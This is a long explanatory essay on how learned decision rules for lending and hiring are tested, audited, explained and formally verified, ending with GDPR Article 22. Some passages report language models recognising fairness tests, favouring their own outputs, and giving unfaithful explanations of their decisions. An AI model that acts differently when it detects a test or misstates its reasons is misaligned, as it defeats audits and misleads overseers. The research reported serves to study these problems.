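Relations are harder to write for text. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer". Terragni reports that the models failed 18% of the time on average. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, for example because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. The models are now old, so the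 18% is weak evidence about current ones. The false alarms are likely to persist, because they come from the ambiguity of language. The lender's income test does not have this problem, because €35,000 is unambiguously more than €31,000.

Castleman and colleagues apply the idea to hiring by taking a résumé that meets a job's requirements and adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications, so they know which candidate is better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in about 90% of pairs that differed by one qualification and 99% of pairs that differed by three. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% to 59% of pairs that differed by one, although most of its mistakes were failures to choose at all. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the design can be reused. It tests whether a screener recognizes the better candidate, whereas a fairness test could be passed by a screener that chose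 at random and so treated every group alike.

### Searching for small changes that flip a decision

A tester can also search directly for failures. She starts with one application, makes a small change to each input in turn, keeps the change that moves the score most, and repeats. With 20 inputs, each moved up or down, a round takes 40 queries, so ten rounds take 400. If the system returns only "yes" or "no", she needs many more, because she can't see whether a small change moved the score.

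Decisions on applicants close to the threshold will flip after almost any change, so the tester should look at how much the score changes and whether the change to the application ought to matter. If moving €50 of debt from one card to another makes the score jump, the model has a fault, and applicants who learn of it can exploit it. Larus and colleagues raised this as a security problem, writing that machine-learned models are "rather easy to deceive or confuse", sometimes through image changes that a person cannot see.

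Hiring systems seem to have a weakness of this kind. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write cover letters and nine models screen them, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. The screeners consistently preferred letters from certain models, regardless of the candidates' qualifications, and also favoured their own, so an applicant might improve her chances by switching chatbots.

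As with metamorphic tests, one bad flip is enough to show that the rule is faulty, but a search that finds none may have missed some, because it covers only applications similar to the ones the tester started from.

### Catalogues of scenarios, and getting it right every time

Random samples contain few unusual cases, so testers also list situations that a system must handle. For a lender, the list might include an applicant with no credit history, a recently divorced applicant with joint debts, and an applicant whose income was entered in cents. Larus and colleagues wanted a similar list for self-driving cars. Testers choose the situations on such a list for their difficulty rather than their frequency, so the pass rate does not estimate how often the system will fail in use.

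A good catalogue of test questions is hard to write. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that are easy for people but that some language model had got wrong, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. They began with 315 families of related questions and had four people try one question from each. They dropped 64 families because too few of the four answered correctly, and another 115 because they found ambiguities, wrong reference answers or other defects. That left 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. They keep about 80% of these questions private so that developers can't train on them.

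Kelly and colleagues then asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would answer a whole family of questions correctly on all 16 tries, four for each question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models grew under it. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

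GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and 92.4% of the time on all 16 tries in a row. The second figure would be only about 70% if errors were random, but the model's errors cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions where its answer varied between tries.

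A screener may misread a job applicant's application every time, or her result may depend on the run. A held-out test that runs each case once doesn't show which problem is present. Rerunning the lender's credit model is pointless because its parameters are fixed, but it is still worth testing close variants of an application.

Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed, so the figures aren't everyday error rates. Individual people answered 90.8% of the tested questions correctly, so they would presumably also struggle to give 16 correct answers out of 16.

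### Paired-application audits

In a paired-application audit, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. Economists have long used such pairs to study discrimination by employers, and researchers now use them to test language models.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models a real American job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The 510-pair difference is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human employers.

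None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. An employer that relied on an audit of the 2023 model would have been wrong about the direction of the 2024 model's bias.

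Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested lending and medical triage as well as hiring. They sent 40,726 requests asking five newer models to rate, decide on or rank applications, and varied only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin that included zero.

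How reassuring this is depends on what the audit could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 positions, about as much as any effect of race they measured, so an auditor who always listed the same group first could easily have confused the two effects.

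The models could also often recognise that they were being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one application under four names and later asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models' answers named a fairness or bias test without prompting. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time. These ties may reflect the identical content rather than the models' recognition of a test, because the models also ranked candidates equal when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In either case, such an obvious test reveals little about how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on disguised tests with candidates of varying quality.

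An audit's result also depends on which output the auditor looks at. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five models, most of them fairly old. The models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, but their job recommendations differed only slightly in seniority. The male and female versions differed in wording as well as names, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. Where the name, title and pronouns alone had a detectable effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

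The lender's model has no name field, so it would automatically pass a test that swaps names. It could still disadvantage a group through inputs that correlate with membership, such as postcode. Text contains similar clues. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested nine language models on 620 résumés, the models could often recover applicants' backgrounds from the prose, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. Paired audits detect only rules that respond to the detail the auditor changed. To detect disadvantage caused by other inputs, a tester needs to compare outcomes between real groups, which again raises the conflict between fairness measures.

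These researchers also wrote their own instructions for general-purpose models. None of them tested an employer's actual screening product, which may combine a model with other rules and data. Outsiders can rarely test such a product without the company's help, which is why Baeza-Yates and Matthews wanted developers to give testers access.

### Trial runs alongside human decisions

Before using a new model, the lender can run it silently for a few months while loan officers keep deciding as before. This shows how well the model handles real applications, including those with missing fields and typing errors, and how often it disagrees with the officers. Reading the disagreements is often the quickest way to find a silly mistake.

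A silent trial doesn't show whether the officers were right to refuse people, because the outcomes of those they refused stay unknown. It also doesn't show how officers will behave once they can see the score.

The lender can fill in the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the lender made 100 such loans at that default rate, it would lose €4,000 on each of 40 and earn €1,000 on each of 60, a net loss of €100,000. It would learn the default rate among refused applicants to within about 10 percentage points. That is expensive for a rough estimate, and it means lending to some people who will get into financial trouble. But the lender has few other direct ways to find out how many good customers it is turning away.

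### Watching for drift after release

All these tests describe the rule, and the people it was applied to, at one moment. Afterwards the applicants may change, or the same kind of applicant may become more or less likely to default. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give the example of a facial recognition system that an organisation starts to use on a different population from the one it was trained on.

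A lender can quickly detect changes in its applicants by tracking its weekly refusal rate. If it handles 50,000 applications a year, or about 960 a week, and normally refuses 15%, chance will usually move the weekly rate by less than 2.3 percentage points. An alarm set at 2.3 points would still go off falsely two or three times a year, and staff would learn to ignore it. An alarm set at 3.5 points would go off falsely about once in seven years, but it would be slower to detect a gradual change. The lender can monitor incomes, debts and missing fields in the same way.

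A change in who defaults is harder to spot, because scores and refusal rates may stay steady while the real risk rises. The lender can track missed first payments, which show up within weeks, but they predict eventual default imperfectly.

A company that rents a language model may also find that the supplier has replaced it. Kelly and colleagues planned to test Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by the time they ran their evaluation, Google was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Terragni recommends rerunning a set of metamorphic tests whenever the model, the instructions or the setting changes, and checking whether the failure rate changes. This takes little work because the tests need no labels. It makes sense to repeat any paired audit at the same time, because the results of Gao and colleagues varied so much between models.

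### What about the cases nobody thought of?

Larus and colleagues argued that testing alone cannot establish how a system will behave in rare situations. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, a random test of 3,000 applications has a 74% chance of missing it. If the system then handles 50,000 applications a year, the fault will affect about five people annually.

The usual reply is to release the system in stages and keep monitoring it. The lender might let the model decide 500 randomly chosen applications, with officers checking every one, then 5,000, then all of them. If testers missed a fault that affects one applicant in 200, the first stage has a 92% chance of exposing it, after two or three bad decisions instead of 250 over a year. Staged release works well for faults this common, but much less well for the one-in-10,000 fault, which has a 61% chance of also getting through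 the 5,000 applications of the second stage undetected.

Staged release also depends on someone noticing the failure and being able to undo it. A lender eventually sees bad loans in its accounts, but it usually doesn't see wrongful refusals there, because those applicants go elsewhere. To find them, it has to pay for officers' checks or test loans and take complaints seriously. Some failures can't be undone, since a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign may kill somebody the first time it fails on the road.

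## Can a learned decision rule be read or proved correct?

Testing from the outside always leaves some inputs untried. An organisation that has the model can also look inside it. The organisation may be able to train a rule that people can read, describe an opaque rule with a simpler one, or prove that a rule has some property for every input in a range.

### Rules short enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions that can seriously harm people. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand, or if its owner keeps it secret.

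Her main example is an alternative to COMPAS, the American reoffending score. The whole rule fits in four lines:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

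This looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS derived it from data. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases, which for a lender with 200,000 past loans means 2,000 of them. CORELS uses theorems to discard most of the possible lists without checking them, and on this data set it found the best list in under a minute.

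Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

The comparison is limited as evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short learned rule can match a commercial product, but she has to rely on other studies for the claim that opaque learned models do no better at predicting reoffending. Because the list is readable, anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, whatever his record, and can object to that.

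Scoring tables are another readable form. In one that Rudin reproduces, a person leaving prison gets a point for being 18 to 24, loses a point for being 40 or over, and gets up to three points for past arrests. The total gives the estimated risk of a new arrest within three years:

| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

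The logistic formula gives these values for z = points − 1. The table is a logistic regression with whole-number parameters, and a clerk can work it out by hand. Rounding the parameters of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it less accurate, so the program that produced this table searched directly for good whole numbers, which is a much harder computation.

Generalized additive models are more flexible. They add up a separate curve for each input, so the estimated risk can fall steeply with age and then level off. A reader can see each curve on a graph. One popular type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

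Reading a decision rule can replace some testing. Sharma and Wehrheim's tests caught wrong signs in logistic regressions, which someone reading the parameters would have seen at once. Reading also helps staff to use information that the model lacks. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant missed two payments because a bank mishandled the transfers. If she has a scoring table, she can see how many points the missed payments account for and correct the score. If she sees only an opaque score of 24%, she has to guess how much to change it.

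Still, a readable rule can be wrong or unfair. It inherits any errors in the labels it was learned from, and making it readable does not remove the conflict between fairness measures.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, such as income and debt in a lender's records.

Consumer lenders have mostly relied on logistic regression since the 1990s, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). The paper cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the percentage chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so random guessing would score 50.

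A newer comparison, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), found almost no gap. Schwartz, Wang and Fang trained models on loans made up to July 2015 through the American platform Lending Club and tested them on later ones. The EBM reached an AUC of 67.4, XGBoost (an opaque ensemble of decision trees) 66.9 and logistic regression 66.5. They did not tune the models much, so XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. They also found that ten inputs worked about as well as all 87.

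The broader evidence points the same way, with exceptions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) shows that the performance gap can depend heavily on the data set and on which readable model is used. On a measure where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.701 on one data set and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974.

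No single readable method is a safe choice either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction problems and found no stable ranking. They also could not predict the best method from the properties of a data set. Methods that search for the shortest rule took much longer to train.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the strong performance of simple rules to noise. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on events that don't appear on any application form, such as a later illness or job loss. No model can predict those events, so many different models are about equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set of good models is large, it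 probably includes a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) makes this argument specifically for data about people, including medical and criminal justice records.

The argument does not guarantee that a simple rule exists for a given problem, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) says this is hard to prove in advance. The argument also fails where there is little noise, as when a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks.

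A lender may also care about gaps that a researcher would call small. Suppose an opaque model refuses the same number of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, but accepts five more applicants who would repay and five fewer who would default. Profit rises from €650,000 to €675,000. For 50,000 applications a year, that is an extra €1.25 million, and 250 more people get loans that they will repay.

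Opaque models are improving too. *TabArena* (2025), which tested 16 models on 51 data sets, found that newer neural networks matched or beat ensembles of boosted trees such as XGBoost. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a network trained in advance for use on many kinds of tables averaged 0.854 on 49 data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. Neither study compares the new networks with the best readable models, so the results do not refute Rudin, but they are a reason to recheck a 2018 finding that complexity brings no benefit.

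The sensible course is to train both a readable model and a black box and measure the difference. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and adding complexity only for a measured gain. Rudin would consider a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator would only have to check a comparison the company had already made. However, a company might put little effort into the readable model to make its own product look better.

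Readable models can also be misleading. Schwartz and colleagues found that one term in their EBM, for income and loan size together, seemed to rate people with high incomes and small loans as riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan size looked sensible. The joint term is only a correction added to those curves, so it doesn't show by itself whom the model rates as risky. Leaving out all such terms barely reduced accuracy, which is a good reason to leave them out. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of policy decisions that found readable models no easier to explain than opaque ones.

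### Imitating an opaque model

If the lender keeps its opaque model, it can train a readable model to imitate the opaque one. The labels are then the opaque model's decisions instead of the borrowers' repayments. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate, and the process rule extraction if it produces a set of if-then rules. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small surrogate to cases similar to a single applicant's.

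Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original give the same output. A useless surrogate can still have high fidelity. The lender's model accepts 850 of 1,000 applicants, so a surrogate that accepts everybody has a fidelity of 85% but cannot explain any refusal. A checker should at least measure fidelity separately for the applicants the lender refused.

Rudin argues that surrogates "must be wrong" somewhere, because a surrogate that always matched the original model would make that model unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the person reading the explanation does not know whether her case is one of them.

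A surrogate can match the model in every recorded case and still use a different rule. Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than €25,000 and ignores postcodes. In the lender's records, everyone in one postcode area earns less than that and everyone elsewhere earns more. A surrogate that refuses everyone from that area would agree with the model perfectly on these records, but it would wrongly suggest that the lender discriminates directly by postcode. To find out which input the model uses, a tester has to change one at a time. If a refused applicant moves to another area, the model still refuses her, but if her income rises to €26,000, it accepts her.

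Rudin thinks that this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race. She would prefer people to call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. (ProPublica's separate finding, that the error rates differed by race, doesn't depend on this.)

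*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends explanations of this kind, arguing that an account of one decision can reveal details that a description of the whole model would miss, as long as researchers check the methods and respect their limits. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also defends them but reports evidence against them, including a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. The defence is strongest for an engineer who uses a surrogate to find suspicious patterns and then checks them on the real model, as Sharma and Wehrheim did with their imitation models. An applicant who gets only the surrogate's reason cannot make that check.

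### Scoring the influence of each input

Another approach gives each input a share of the responsibility for a score. The most common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. A toy model shows how they work. It has two inputs, income x₁ and debt x₂, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

s = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The lender approves if s is above 0, so here a high score is good. The function max(0, y) turns negative numbers into 0. This network has two units that apply this function, while large neural networks have thousands or millions.

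An applicant with high income and low debt, at (0.8, 0.2), scores 1.2. A reference applicant at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0. To explain the difference, we turn the reference applicant into the real one by changing one input at a time, and note how much each change adds. The order matters, so we try both orders and take the average:

| | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income changed first | 0.3 | 0.9 |
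| Debt changed first | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The two values always add up to the full difference of 1.2, but they depend on the reference. If the reference is instead a person at (0.2, 0.2), who has the same debt as the applicant and also scores 0, her income accounts for all 1.2 points. Both answers are correct, so a report that lists influences without naming the reference is incomplete.

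Twenty inputs have about a million combinations of changed and unchanged inputs, so SHAP relies on shortcuts. Schwartz and colleagues note that when two inputs are correlated, SHAP may split the influence between them, or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. In the second case, a lender could report that an applicant's income helped her application while her salary hurt it.

For images, the equivalent is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "flute". The two look nearly identical, so a map can show which pixels a network used without showing how it used them.

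### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model that screens applications can also give a reason for its decision. The reason may sound plausible even if it is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the decision. Baeza-Yates and Matthews warned against such after-the-fact rationalisation.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason is faithful by checking whether it helps predict what the model will do next. If a screener really refused an applicant because of missed payments, it should treat a similar applicant without missed payments differently. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they carry information about the model's behaviour. But for the best models, they corrected only about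 a third of the wrong predictions.

A more direct test is to ask the model which edit to the input would change its answer, then make the edit and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That trend can't continue for long, since a model that passed half the time would reach 100% after about four doublings. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, size stopped making a clear difference once models reached a modest level of ability. The results need not conflict, because finding an edit that changes one answer is a different task from describing a rule that covers many cases.

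*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests may not suit language models at all. The same model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and asking it to explain itself may change its decision. Testers can partly address these problems by repeating each case many times and asking for reasons the same way in testing as in use. The safest approach for an employer or lender is to treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis, and test it by changing the input as the reason suggests and checking whether the decision changes.

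### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification aims for certainty about a narrower question. The checker specifies a set of inputs and a property, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. For the toy model and the applicant at (0.8, 0.2), one such property is that the lender still approves if income and debt each change by up to 0.1. Testing cannot cover every such change because there are infinitely many.

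The simplest method uses interval bounds. The program works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, step by step:

| | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| s | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0 to 2.0 |

The program calculates a lower bound on s by doubling the lowest value of the first term and subtracting the highest value of the second. Approval requires a score above 0. For changes up to 0.1, the bound is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which proves approval. For changes up to 0.2, it is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which leaves approval unproven.

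The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest value of the first term, which occurs at an income of 0.6, with the highest value of the second, which occurs at an income of 1.0. No applicant has both incomes. The true minimum is 0.4, at (0.6, 0.4).

Splitting the income range in two proves that s is above 0 for every applicant in it. If income is between 0.6 and 0.8, the first term is at least 0.2 and the second at most 0.2, so s is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If income is between 0.8 and 1.0, the first term is at least 0.4 and the second at most 0.4, so s is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

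Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. The program can replace the second term with the straight line 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6), which is never below the term in this range, instead of with the term's highest value. Then s is at least 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.3, whose smallest value is 0.2, which again proves approval. The line works better because it still varies with income, as the first term does.

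An exact solver finds the true minimum by treating each max(0, y) as two cases. In this range x₁ − x₂ is always positive, so only the second unit needs splitting. When x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, s equals 2x₁ − 2x₂. Otherwise it equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Both are lowest at (0.6, 0.4), where s is 0.4. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 1.2 − 4d for changes up to d, so the approval is safe for any d below 0.3. At d = 0.3, the solver finds a counterexample at (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0 and the lender refuses.

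Exact solving takes a lot of computation because there are so many cases. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical tools therefore use bounds to settle most units and split into cases only where necessary, a strategy called branch and bound.

### What current verifiers can do

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The researchers who built Reluplex, a pioneering solver from 2017, introduced these problems. At the time, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 problems within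 a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

Tools can sometimes verify much larger networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A narrow range of inputs helps, because most units then stay on one side of zero, as the first unit did in the toy model, and need no splitting.

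Other networks remain difficult. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 problems on image classifiers trained to resist small changes. The winning tool failed to settle 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the hardest classifier. Those failed attempts alone used about 35 days of machine time. This training also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. One classifier got 84% of them right, and the tool could prove 66% safe. The same kind of network, trained to resist changes four times as large, got 57% right, and the tool could prove 35% safe.

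Small changes can also make road-sign classifiers misclassify images. The competition included 45 problems on networks that recognise German traffic signs. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of them and proved none of the properties.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, add more complicated operations. The competition included two very small image transformers, with two and three layers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 but came tenth overall. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the people who set these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers elsewhere as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

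Verifiers are software, and they have bugs. The fourth-placed tool had 94 answers marked down in this way, and the winner had one. The second-placed tool had none, even though its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code. Rounding is another problem, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the model rounds every number. An applicant extremely close to the threshold might then get a different answer from the one that was proved. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

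The competition covers neural networks, whereas lenders often use ensembles of decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants into groups, called leaves, and adds a fixed amount to an applicant's score depending on the leaf. An exact solver looks for a set of leaves, one from each tree, that a single applicant could reach and that would flip the decision. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, though no applicant could reach most of them. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees, the type that XGBoost produces, seemed easier to verify than random forests, another common type. So proofs are realistic for a credit model of modest size, and a lender that wants them has a reason to keep its model small.

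### Writing the property down

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Some useful properties are easy to write down, such as the earlier metamorphic relation that a pay rise should never turn an approval into a refusal. A short proof shows that the toy model always satisfies this relation. Every approved applicant must have x₁ greater than x₂, because otherwise the first term would be 0. Raising x₁ by some amount then adds twice that amount to the first term and subtracts at most that amount through the second. The score therefore rises, so every approved applicant stays approved after any pay rise.

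This property compares two applicants, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of the model at once. The competition's new problem format allows that. Its 2026 problems included 50 on whether ACAS Xu networks respond consistently in one direction, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

Other natural-sounding properties are impossible to satisfy. For example, no rule with a threshold can guarantee that a tiny change will never flip a decision, because it could do so for applicants right next to the threshold. The checker has to choose which applicants to protect and how large a change to allow, and she can't determine mathematically whether €50 or €5,000 of income is the right figure.

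Fairness is harder to prove. A verifier can try to prove that changing an applicant's recorded sex, and nothing else, never changes the decision. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) draws on research that verifies fairness properties of tree models and neural networks. But the lender's model has no field for sex, so it would pass automatically, just as it would pass a name-swapping audit. Equal false positive rates are a different kind of property, because they depend on facts the model doesn't contain: how many applicants of each kind there are and who would have repaid.

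"Creditworthy" cannot be a property that a verifier checks, because nobody can write a formula for who will repay. A verifier can prove that the applicant at (0.8, 0.2) would still be approved if her income fell slightly, but not that she will repay the loan.

The same difficulty arises with language. One set of competition problems concerned small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when users are asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers wrote paraphrases of each sentence, converted them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. Verification tools then had to prove that the network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase the researchers didn't think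 of may fall outside it.

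## When may a machine decide alone under EU data protection law?

Neither a test nor a proof can establish that a rule judged a particular applicant correctly. Article 22 of the GDPR addresses this doubt by limiting which decisions an organisation may leave to software alone. The limit depends on how a decision affects a person, so it covers a four-line rule as well as a neural network.

### What Article 22 covers

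Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, for example when an authority stops a benefit. The preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The hypothetical lender therefore falls under the article if its software refuses applicants with no person involved.

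The rule doesn't cover smaller effects. Choosing which advertisement a person sees generally doesn't count, as the trade publication PPC Land notes. It is less clear whether sorting applications counts. If the lender's software sends an application to a specialist and the answer comes a day later, the effect is probably too slight. The UK Home Office's sorting tool can delay a wedding by up to seventy days, which is much harder to call insignificant.

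An organisation may still let a machine decide alone in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards itself. At a minimum, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So even where software may refuse her without prior review, she can afterwards ask for a review by someone with the power to change the result. She also has a right to information about the logic involved.

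"Necessary" is the hardest word to apply. The lender receives 50,000 applications a year. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or ten full-time jobs, and the lender might argue that it couldn't then offer quick, cheap loans. But it needs people mainly for the refusals. It could let the software approve 85% of applicants and send the other 7,500 to officers, which would take 2,500 hours, or one and a half jobs. If one and a half jobs are enough to protect applicants, the lender will struggle to show that fully automatic refusals are necessary.

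Consent is hard to rely on because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. An applicant has little freedom to refuse if the only alternative is to go without a loan. The lender has a stronger case that consent was freely given if the applicant can choose to have an officer decide instead.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest; a contract is not enough. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they reveal such a trait indirectly, so a lender whose model processes bank statements may unintentionally use sensitive data, such as payments to a clinic or a union.

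### A ban, or a right that people have to invoke?

Lawyers long disagreed about the effect of the word "right" in Article 22. Some thought the article works like a right to object, so that the lender may refuse people automatically until somebody complains. The wording and the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights support this reading. Others read it as a ban with exceptions, which would make an automatic refusal outside those exceptions unlawful even if the applicant never complains.

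The safeguards make more sense if Article 22(1) of the GDPR is read as a ban. When a lender refuses someone under the contract exception, that person can already demand human intervention. If people to whom no exception applies also had to ask before a human looked at their case, it would hardly matter whether an exception applied.

In 2018, the official guidelines on automated decisions treated Article 22 as a ban, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The Court described Article 22(1) as a "prohibition in principle", which people do not have to invoke individually.

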